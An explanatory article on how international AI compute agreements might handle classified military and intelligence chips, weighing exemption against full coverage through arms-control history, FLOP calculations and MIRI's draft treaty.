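# Classified military and intelligence AI computing under an international verification regime

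## What is being verified, and what classified computing is

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how states and companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Rival states are unlikely to sign such an agreement on trust, so most proposals include a verification regime, meaning the declarations, inspections and technical measures that the parties would use to check each other's compliance. These regimes usually centre on AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the common unit for comparing them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, often in buildings and on networks closed to foreign inspectors. Covering these chips would close a gap in an agreement, but it would require states to open some of their most secret sites.

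### Why agreements would regulate chips

An AI model is made from data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Data and algorithms are files, and a state has almost no way to prove that it has kept no copy of a file, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report. They think monitoring the people who write the algorithms is probably infeasible too.

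*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists five reasons to verify AI through compute. Frontier training requires it, and the amount required has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Because chips are physical objects, large clusters of them are easier to detect than data or code. An owner can deny chips to others. Inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

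Harack and colleagues add that the stock of chips is finite, so the more chips inspectors can tie to declared and permitted work, the fewer remain for anything banned. For secret sites, this matters more than any of the previous points. The argument is weaker if a state makes chips in secret, though the money and engineers it commits to known factories are not available for hidden ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), bases its whole framework on this kind of accounting. An inspecting state has to satisfy itself that declared models and outputs were produced as the developer claims and have the properties the rules require, that known data centres did nothing beyond what their owners declared, and that no hidden data centres exist. Failure on any one of these is enough to defeat the regime, because a cheat would exploit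 the weakest check.

### The kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a cap on training, the process that produces a model by adjusting it against large amounts of data. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it takes. The compute threshold is the number of FLOP at which a ban or a reporting duty begins. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) targets two violations: a training run that breaks the agreed rules, for instance by exceeding a set number of FLOP, and a data centre above an agreed capacity.

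A duty to declare is milder. Under the model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the chips would check for that notice before granting access. A training run of any size could then be lawful, and the violation would be failing to declare it.

A ban on certain uses is the hardest to check. Baker and colleagues' examples include a halt on developing or widely deploying a model while it poses unmanageable security risks, and a restriction on frontier models built for military purposes. They suggest that negotiators could write the military restriction as a limit on data, such as a bar on training with weapons data. But they acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military applications, and most of their methods cannot verify small-scale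 computing.

How much an inspector has to learn depends on the rule. Checking a cap can require only one number, while checking a ban on uses requires finding out what the chips computed. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules about data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, but they rate detailed regulation of AI-enabled weapons as only partly verifiable even then. Baker and colleagues add a caution, relevant to every rule here, that inspectors may confirm a run stayed under a threshold without anyone knowing whether the threshold was the right one.

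### How much computation a chip can do

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice, which is below 100% because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

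An H100 can do about 2×10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. At 50% utilisation it does about 10^15 a second, or roughly 3×10^22 FLOP over a year (about 3.15×10^7 seconds). With 16-bit numbers, the peak speed and the yearly total both halve, so a treaty would have to state how it counts operations in different formats.

Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with about 10^25 FLOP. By the chip-year figure, that is around 320 H100s running for a year, or just under 4,000 for a month. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs would have passed 10^26 FLOP by late 2026. Baker and colleagues call computing "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Five thousand H100s running for three months perform about 4×10^25 FLOP, so this definition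 covers runs of the 2024 size but not ones much smaller.

Utilisation is the hardest term for an outsider to observe, but an inspector who only wants an upper limit does not need it, because no chip runs above 100% of its peak. A hundred H100s cannot exceed about 6×10^24 FLOP in a year, whatever software they run, so the inspector does not need to see the software. However, one training run can spread over several sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. A limit for one building therefore does not cap the size of a training run unless inspectors have limits for the other sites too.

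The formula also counts training a model and using one (inference) the same way, so a chip-year spent translating intercepted messages can give the same total as a chip-year spent training a banned model.

### What makes computing classified

Computing is classified when the data, the software or the existence of the work is an official secret. The United States grades secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do. China's state secrets law also has three grades. Information about a particular programme or source may also be placed in a compartment, which restricts it to a named list of people. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance must need the information for their work to be admitted to a compartment.

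Agencies do this work on networks with no ordinary connection to the internet. The US Defense Department labels its classified cloud environments Impact Level 6 and 7, and commercial cloud companies supply some of them. Staff move data in and out through controlled transfer points. Equipment that has stored secret data is usually classified at the same level as the data, so it cannot freely leave the building. Secure facilities may also need shielding, because electronic equipment emits signals that an eavesdropper can sometimes recover information from.

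The people who operate and maintain classified computers need a security clearance, which requires a background investigation and normally citizenship, so a foreign inspector would not usually qualify.

All of this hinders verification even when no one intends to cheat. A device that reports on a chip to an outside body opens a path out of a network built to have none. A chip that an inspector wants to take away and examine may hold secret data.

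Facts about a workload can be secret even when nobody sees the workload itself. US rules allow officials to classify a collection of facts that are individually harmless. Suppose a rival receives hourly power readings from an intelligence agency's data centre. If consumption jumps whenever a certain fleet leaves port, the rival learns what the agency watches and how quickly it reacts. This is called collateral inference, meaning what an inspecting state can deduce from compliance data beyond compliance itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly says that even location and computing capacity may reveal other strategic information.

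### What an agency may want to hide

Classified computing involves several kinds of secrets, and an agency may care far more about protecting some than others. Each verification method exposes different ones.

| What the agency hides | What a rival could gain | Checks that tend to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| That a facility exists | A target for attack or espionage | Lists of declared sites, chip location tracking, satellite images |
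| Its capacity | The scale and budget of a programme | Chip counts, power meters, customs records |
| Its models | A copy, or knowledge of their weaknesses | Tests on the model, taps on the links between chips, re-execution |
| Its data | What the agency has collected, and from whom | Training records, re-execution |
| Its purpose | Which operations the work supports | Staff interviews, code reviews, the timing of workloads |

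Re-execution means running part of a declared computation again to check that the declaration was true. It requires the model and the data, so it exposes both unless the two sides trust the machine that reruns it. Power meters and bandwidth monitors attached to existing chips, by contrast, reveal how much computing a site does and when, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that they cannot verify the content of a computation.

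The existence of a large site may already be no secret. Wasil and colleagues note that infrared satellite images can detect a data centre's heat, though an owner can build underground or pump the heat into a body of water. Harack and colleagues reasonably conclude that a state loses nothing from an inspection that reveals only what foreign intelligence has already found. A military might therefore accept a chip count at a known site but refuse to confirm the location of a hidden one. Harack and colleagues worry that armed forces that regard chips as part of their strength will not want an adversary to know where all of them are. Even in peacetime, a list of sites would help someone planning a cyberattack.

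States may also want to hide their weaknesses. Harack and colleagues note that an honest inspection would expose a state that has been bluffing about its power. They also cite Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. A refusal to open a site is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of banned activity there.

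### Where negotiations stand

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force caps AI training, requires states to declare large training runs to each other, or gives inspectors access to AI chips. The presidents of the United States and China ended a September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. They planned a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

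By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. In remarks quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he spoke of warning each other about serious incidents, sharing good practice in testing models before release, and keeping human judgment in command, but did not mention counting chips.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained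 how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chip inspections would not help much, because inspectors cannot tell who approved a strike by counting processors.

More talks may follow. The Korea Times reported in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) that, in early December, another meeting between the two presidents was days away and their armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. But VOA reported that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would almost certainly include a verification regime.

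The verification equipment is not ready either. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for developing verification hardware that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

### The conflict, and four answers to it

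Accounting for chips works only if inspectors can account for nearly all of them, and the chips that states most want to keep from inspectors may be the ones a rival most fears. The amounts need not be large. Imagine a country with a million H100s that exempts 1% of them for defence. Those 10,000 chips could do about 3×10^26 FLOP in a year, some thirty times the biggest training runs of 2024. Most proposals so far have dealt with civilian AI, and Harack and colleagues describe the governance of military AI as underexplored. The proposals that do take it up give four different answers:

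- The agreement exempts defence and intelligence computing, because states would otherwise refuse to sign.
- The agreement monitors military chips on the same terms as everyone else's, because any exemption would be the obvious place to cheat.
- The agreement covers secret sites but inspects them through separate channels, under negotiated limits on what the inspectors may see.
- The agreement exempts only hardware too limited to carry out a banned computation, whoever owns it.

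## The case for exempting defence and intelligence compute

The simplest way to deal with secret computing is to exempt it from monitoring. Under a blanket exemption, inspectors would monitor AI chips in companies, universities and civilian ministries, while armed forces and intelligence agencies would run theirs, the "exempt compute", without declaring them. Most of the argument for this comes from arms-control theory and existing AI law. The case below uses the theorists' work to support an exemption for AI chips, which they were not defending. One of them, Mark Daley, prefers a different remedy.

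### A partial agreement or none

Governments have often refused to open secret sites, even when they would have learned a good deal about a rival from inspections. In 1984, while the US government was working out its position on a chemical weapons ban, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed any rule that would let Moscow gain access to unrelated military or intelligence sites simply by lodging a complaint. They also objected to proposing terms that the United States could not itself accept. In the 1990s Washington rejected routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect its biodefence work, although it had recently learned of an enormous Soviet weapons programme. Governments could well make the same choice about the computers that process their intercepted messages.

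Verification is also technically harder at these sites. Harack and colleagues judge that very few verification mechanisms are workable in military and intelligence settings, while more are workable in civilian computing. If negotiators insist on including military and intelligence sites, they may wait years for suitable equipment, and nobody will be monitoring any chips in the meantime.

If the imaginary country with a million H100s exempts 1% of them, inspectors see 990,000 chips, whereas without an agreement they see none. But the 10,000 exempt chips become more valuable as the agreement becomes stricter. In an open race, a rival with hundreds of thousands of chips has little to fear from them. If everyone else has to stop at 10^25 FLOP, the exempt chips could do thirty times that in a year. The argument that partial verification is better than none is therefore stronger for an agreement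 that only requires states to declare large runs than for one that bans them.

### What the agencies are likely to run

An exemption would weaken verification less if most classified computing is not large-scale training. Companies have led frontier AI development, and an agency can buy an already trained model from one of them and use it to translate documents or search images.

This takes little computing. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) per token, or word fragment, that it processes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would therefore need about 7×10^22 FLOP to process a billion tokens a day for a year. About a dozen H100s could do this even at 10% of their peak speed. An agency could process several hundred million words a day on equipment far too small to be mistaken for a frontier training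 cluster.

However, a trillion tokens a day would take about 12,000 chips, and AI agents that reason at length before answering can use tokens very quickly. An agency might also want to train a model on its own intercepts. Outsiders cannot check the mix of work because the exemption hides it. And if agencies need only a few chips, they do not need an unlimited exemption. Proposals to exempt only hardware too limited to break the rules start from this point.

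### The trade-off between transparency and security

The theoretical basis for an exemption comes from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could save money by agreeing to stay at the same relative strength with fewer weapons. They seldom do, and fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why, because a state could prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access. Coe and Vaynman argue that states avoid such agreements because this access also reveals other things.

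They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In slightly simplified notation, a deal deters secret arming when:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm in any one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is how much better off the cheat is if armed than if caught and punished. S is what the deal saves the two sides together by avoiding an arms race or a war, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because the new weapon appears or because monitoring catches the attempt first.

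With invented values of 10% for λ, 60 for G, 1 for k and 20 for S, and no discounting, monitoring has to catch cheating one time in six. If G rises to 90, it has to catch cheating one time in three. Monitoring can therefore be imperfect, but it has to improve as the prize grows, and a state that expects advanced AI to be decisive will think the prize is very large.

That gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because the watching state learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Past a certain point, it would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal, so the watched state refuses to open up that far. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness gave the watching state no such advantage, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

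The gap between the two levels depends on what is being limited and where. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on making it into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, could happen at many military bases, and is easy to pass off as testing conventional explosives, so inspectors would have to see far more. A commercial data centre is more like the production plant, while an intelligence agency's data centre is more like the military base because it holds other secrets close to what inspectors need to check.

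States have sometimes had reason to fear that arms inspections would expose their weaknesses or help their enemies. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the years of construction. They made no such agreement on armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. In Iraq in the 1990s, the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, so Saddam Hussein's fear of inspectors had some basis.

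An exemption for secret computing would spare from inspection the sites where states can tolerate the least openness, but the other side would still need just as much detection. The warship treaties worked because outsiders could see violations without inspections, but satellite images of a military data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a model or translating radio traffic. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore supports an exemption only where a state's own intelligence can make up for the missing inspections, or where the exempt chips could not do much harm.

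States can sometimes ease the trade-off by designing better inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after US negotiators decided that they could not accept inspections anywhere at any time on their own side, and dropped their demand for them. They settled on narrower inspections, which included using a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

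The type of rivalry may also matter. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that during domestic political uncertainty, states that had relied on informal understandings choose lightly monitored arms control agreements, while states that had expected to be deceived take a risk on intensive verification. If Washington and Beijing belong in the second group, an agreement that leaves a large area unmonitored may not reassure either.

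### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better sensors and analysis can help inspectors learn more about compliance while seeing less of everything else, but can also narrow the room for agreement. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. This would warn each side of the other's large training runs without capping them. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

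The trouble develops in a loop:

1. The inspected state worries about collateral inference. A series of attestations, or signed statements from hardware about what it has run, could reveal how often a laboratory experiments. Records of chip failures could reveal how reliable the country's computing is. A rival can combine these with satellite images and hiring data, or store them until it has better AI to analyse them.
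2. The inspected state therefore restricts the data it provides.
3. The monitoring state becomes less certain about compliance. Better analysis recovers some of that certainty, but it also makes it harder to say what else the data might reveal, so the inspected state assumes the worst.
4. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
5. Meeting the higher standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the original worry worse.

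Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else they pick up, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. The body running the system would state in advance what each method could leak, test whether repeated queries or combination with other data would cause leaks, and limit how long anyone keeps the results. Daley acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether filterability can work against a hostile state, and that no safeguard can stop an intelligence agency from drawing on other sources. The aim is to slow the loop, since nothing will break it entirely.

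An exemption is a cruder remedy. It stops the loop at the first step for the most sensitive sites, because the state discloses nothing about them. But it makes the fourth step easier, because opponents can point to a whole class of computers that nobody inspects.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a similar case. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. They attribute this gap to the risk that inspections would give the United States targets for a future attack, and argue that imperfect transparency can still be enough to support a deal. It was enough to get this one signed, but President Trump withdrew in 2018, and one of his complaints was that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites.

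### Exemption is the default in AI law

The European Union has already exempted some defence and intelligence systems from its AI rules. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 2*, excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, but it applies to any type of entity, including private contractors. Under the same article, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

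The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act excluded only military systems. The governments of the member states added exclusions for defence and national security in their negotiating position of December 2022. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, bases the legal justification on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military AI, the recital also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*.

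Under the same recital, the Act applies to any system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes, although armed forces remain free to use it for defence. The Act also applies when a police force adopts a military system, but not to an army's military use of a civilian system.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law, under which EU rules apply when a state protects national security by imposing duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. A future judgment could therefore narrow the exclusion.

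The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence altogether, in line with the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which keeps defence out of its work. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights obligations, and its democratic institutions.

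These texts are good evidence of what governments will sign, but weaker evidence that an exemption would work in a compute agreement. The AI Act protects people in Europe from harmful products, and it can do most of that without covering military AI. The parties to a compute agreement would be trying to reassure each other, and military AI may be what worries them most. The AI Act also defines its exemption by purpose, which a foreign inspector cannot determine by looking at a rack of chips. A compute agreement would have to define its exemption by something visible, such as the building or a list of chips, and states could abuse that definition.

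### What the 1963 test ban left out

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground tests, is the best-known case of negotiators exempting what they could not check on acceptable terms. Early that year, the United States and the Soviet Union were still discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would occasionally have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Moscow regarded compulsory inspections as a cover for espionage. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

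Both sides of the debate over a complete nuclear test ban drew on real technical uncertainty. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed that a cheating state would find ideal conditions, while supporters stressed how hard this method would be and the consequences of being caught.

The negotiators ended up banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The Americans, Soviets and British stopped testing in the open air, and radioactive fallout declined over the following years. That was a large gain for public health, and it required no inspectors. But the three countries carried out more nuclear explosions after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground, so the treaty did little to slow the development of new warheads. It also reduced the fallout that had made the public care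 about testing. Negotiators did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

A compute agreement with a military exemption could have a similar result, with civilian development under control and military development continuing out of sight. The comparison may even understate the problem, because underground testing contained most of the nuclear fallout, while training a model in a military data centre does not make it any safer.

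An agreement can start with a gap and close it later. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that has the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments are willing.

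The same history contains two warnings against a permanent exemption. Early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and governments greatly strengthened the system only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. States also proved willing to share sensitive information. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. An exemption that expires unless the parties renew it would fit this record better than one with no end date.

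## The case for covering every chip, military ones included

The opposite view is that an agreement should cover all hardware capable of breaking it, whoever owns it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, state the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. This principle depends only on capacity, and an H100 does the same arithmetic for an army as for a company, so it applies equally to both.

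### Where an exempt cluster fits

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcement into three sub-problems:

- **Escape from control.** No monitored facility may break the agreement. Inspectors, cameras and checks on the chips serve this purpose.
- **Uncontrolled acquisition.** Every new chip that could contribute to a violation must end up in a monitored facility, so inspectors track chips from the factory onwards.
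- **Hidden capacity.** Inspectors must find existing chips that nobody has declared, then monitor or dismantle them.

An agreement that exempts military clusters permits uncontrolled acquisition, because new chips go from the factory to a site that nobody monitors. Once installed, they are as dangerous as hidden chips, even if every foreign intelligence service knows where they are, since the agreement gives inspectors no right to monitor or dismantle them. Measures to stop chips from escaping control do not apply either, because these chips were never under control.

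Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as violations require less computing. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling equipment looks out of place on a small building. The cooling for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, though Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge a single analysis is weak evidence for the 10,000-chip figure. They also cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owners actively hide them.

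If all new chips go to monitored sites, the search for hidden ones is needed only once, when the agreement begins. If military chips are exempt, unmonitored sites keep receiving new ones and the search has to continue. However, if an army can hide tens of thousands of chips anyway, covering the ones it admits to owning achieves less than it appears to. Full coverage would still make hiding chips a violation, which a whistleblower could expose.

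Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal and sovereignty disputes, which are likely to be the main obstacles at a military site. Their principle describes what a watertight regime needs, but states may still reject it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from which Koopmanschap and Barten adapted their three sub-problems. The researchers propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning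 and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

Article IV sets the limits on training:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the coalition.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and give supervised access to all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, must approve it in writing.
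- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

An intelligence agency could do some work within these limits. It could adapt a 100-billion-parameter model to about 17 billion tokens of its own intercepts before reaching 10^22 FLOP, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token in training. Beyond that, it would have to show the intercepts to Chinese or American inspectors. The draft allows the technical body to authorise larger runs for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but none of its named examples is military. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence, so a defence ministry could not excuse one by saying that the model only identifies ships.

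A covered chip cluster is any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, share fast connections or work together over a network. Article V would require each state to put all such clusters in declared facilities within 120 days, and give the technical body a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors might also need to be able to reach every cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, which would be hard to arrange for a warship carrying more than 16 H100s.

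An agency would have to disclose a site's existence and capacity before anyone asked what the chips were doing. The technical body would pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 US-Soviet arms treaty, as a precedent for sharing the locations of such sites.

### Why the limit is 16 H100s

The limit on unmonitored clusters follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which gives about 0.99×10^15 operations a second. For 16 chips:

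16 × 0.99×10^15 ≈ 1.58×10^16 FLOP a second

10^22 ÷ (1.58×10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58×10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore reach the reporting threshold in a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the ban threshold, or one year at 100% utilisation. Larger clusters would get there much faster. The last column below applies the same speed to a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the level in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

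| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

The imaginary country could use its 10,000 exempt chips to break the draft's training ban in little more than a day. Even 1,000 would be enough to do it in under two weeks, between two inspections of chips that aren't exempt. An agency could still keep the dozen or so H100s it needs to process a billion tokens a day, but not a data centre.

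### Six ways of checking

Counting chips is not enough at a declared site, because the owner may lawfully have thousands of them. Article VII, paragraph 1 therefore requires continuous on-site verification and lists six methods that the technical body could use:

| Method | How it works | What it would mean at a secret site |
|---|---|---|
| In-person inspectors | Inspectors have continuing access to the facility | Foreigners work inside a secure building |
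| Tamper-proof cameras | Cameras watch the equipment | They may also record staff and deliveries |
| Power, heat and network measurements | Sensors outside the chips record their activity | A rival may learn when the agency is busy |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Functions built into or attached to a chip report or restrict its use | The Executive Council may be able to switch the chip off |
| Declarations | The operator reports what the chips ran | The agency has to describe its work |
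| Re-execution | Inspectors coordinate a second run of declared work and compare the results | The model and data must be available for the second run |

Scher and colleagues would like to rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms eventually, because these would require fewer intrusive inspections. But they think owners could bypass the security features of current chips, and that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state are two to five years away. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access, the method that people running secret facilities would find hardest to accept.

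### When nobody can verify a chip

Under Article VII, paragraph 3, if the technical body judges that current methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Inspectors or another approved method must then continually confirm that the chips stay off. The owner therefore has to make verification possible or lose the use of the hardware, even if the suspicious state has not proved that anyone cheated.

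Suppose an intelligence agency has 1,000 H100s searching intercepted radio traffic, and it refuses to admit inspectors or install sensors. A blanket exemption would let it carry on, but the draft would require it to stop using the chips, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, and let someone check that they were idle. That check would reveal much less than monitoring a live workload, since an idle chip processes no secrets. The draft also discourages keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers, so the agency might keep its ordinary databases running. Paragraph 5 would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but it would not exempt those sites.

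Koopmanschap and Barten also treat shutdown as the last resort, reasoning that an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. But in a military data centre, the operator works for the government that is under suspicion.

The draft's voting rules weaken the power-off rule for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Any member of the Executive Council, but no other state, can veto the technical body's decisions, so either country could apparently block an order to shut down its own data centre. Either could also block a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), which needs the council's unanimous approval. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence, sanctions or, as a last resort under Article XII, a cyber or military attack on the site.

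The rule is also easier to apply to training than to inference. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. Paragraph 4 would allow limits on the connections between chips to help verify that nobody is training a new model. In August 2025 they thought existing models could not obviously advance superintelligence much by themselves. Once models can do that, an agency will not be able to reassure a rival by showing that it never trains models.

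### Whether states would refuse

Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or near miss. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat.

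Under the same proposal, the two governments would reach the full agreement in stages. They would begin with a joint declaration and limited information sharing. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres but not the models themselves. They would test verification methods together before accepting the full limits. States would have a reason to join, since only members could own or operate large clusters. But a state that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its clusters, which might make a defence ministry more reluctant to join.

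Coe and Vaynman's model supports part of this reply. If superintelligence would kill the people who built it, the prize for cheating, G, is much smaller. With the invented values used earlier (10% for λ, 1 for k and 20 for S), a deal needs no monitoring once G falls below 30. This is a problem for the draft, because the belief that would persuade states to open their military sites would also make opening them less necessary. Complete coverage matters most when one government thinks it could win the race safely, or suspects that its rival thinks so, and those governments are the least likely to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to hold even against leaders who wrongly see superintelligence as beneficial, but they rely partly on the threat of force to restrain those leaders.

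### Whether the threshold is too low

Training runs of 10^24 FLOP are no longer exceptional. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. A critic could reasonably ask why an army should have to declare a cluster of sixteen H100s, which would need some 200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the scale that the largest runs have probably passed.

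MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies conservative limits partly by the difficulty of knowing how much computation dangerous capabilities require. The computation needed for a given capability also falls as training methods improve, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what 10^26 achieves now. The draft agreement therefore also bans research into more efficient training, because the limit on clusters would otherwise have to keep falling until it reached consumer computers.

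They also argue that the burden on ordinary people would be small. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. The technical body could revise the limit, perhaps down to eight.

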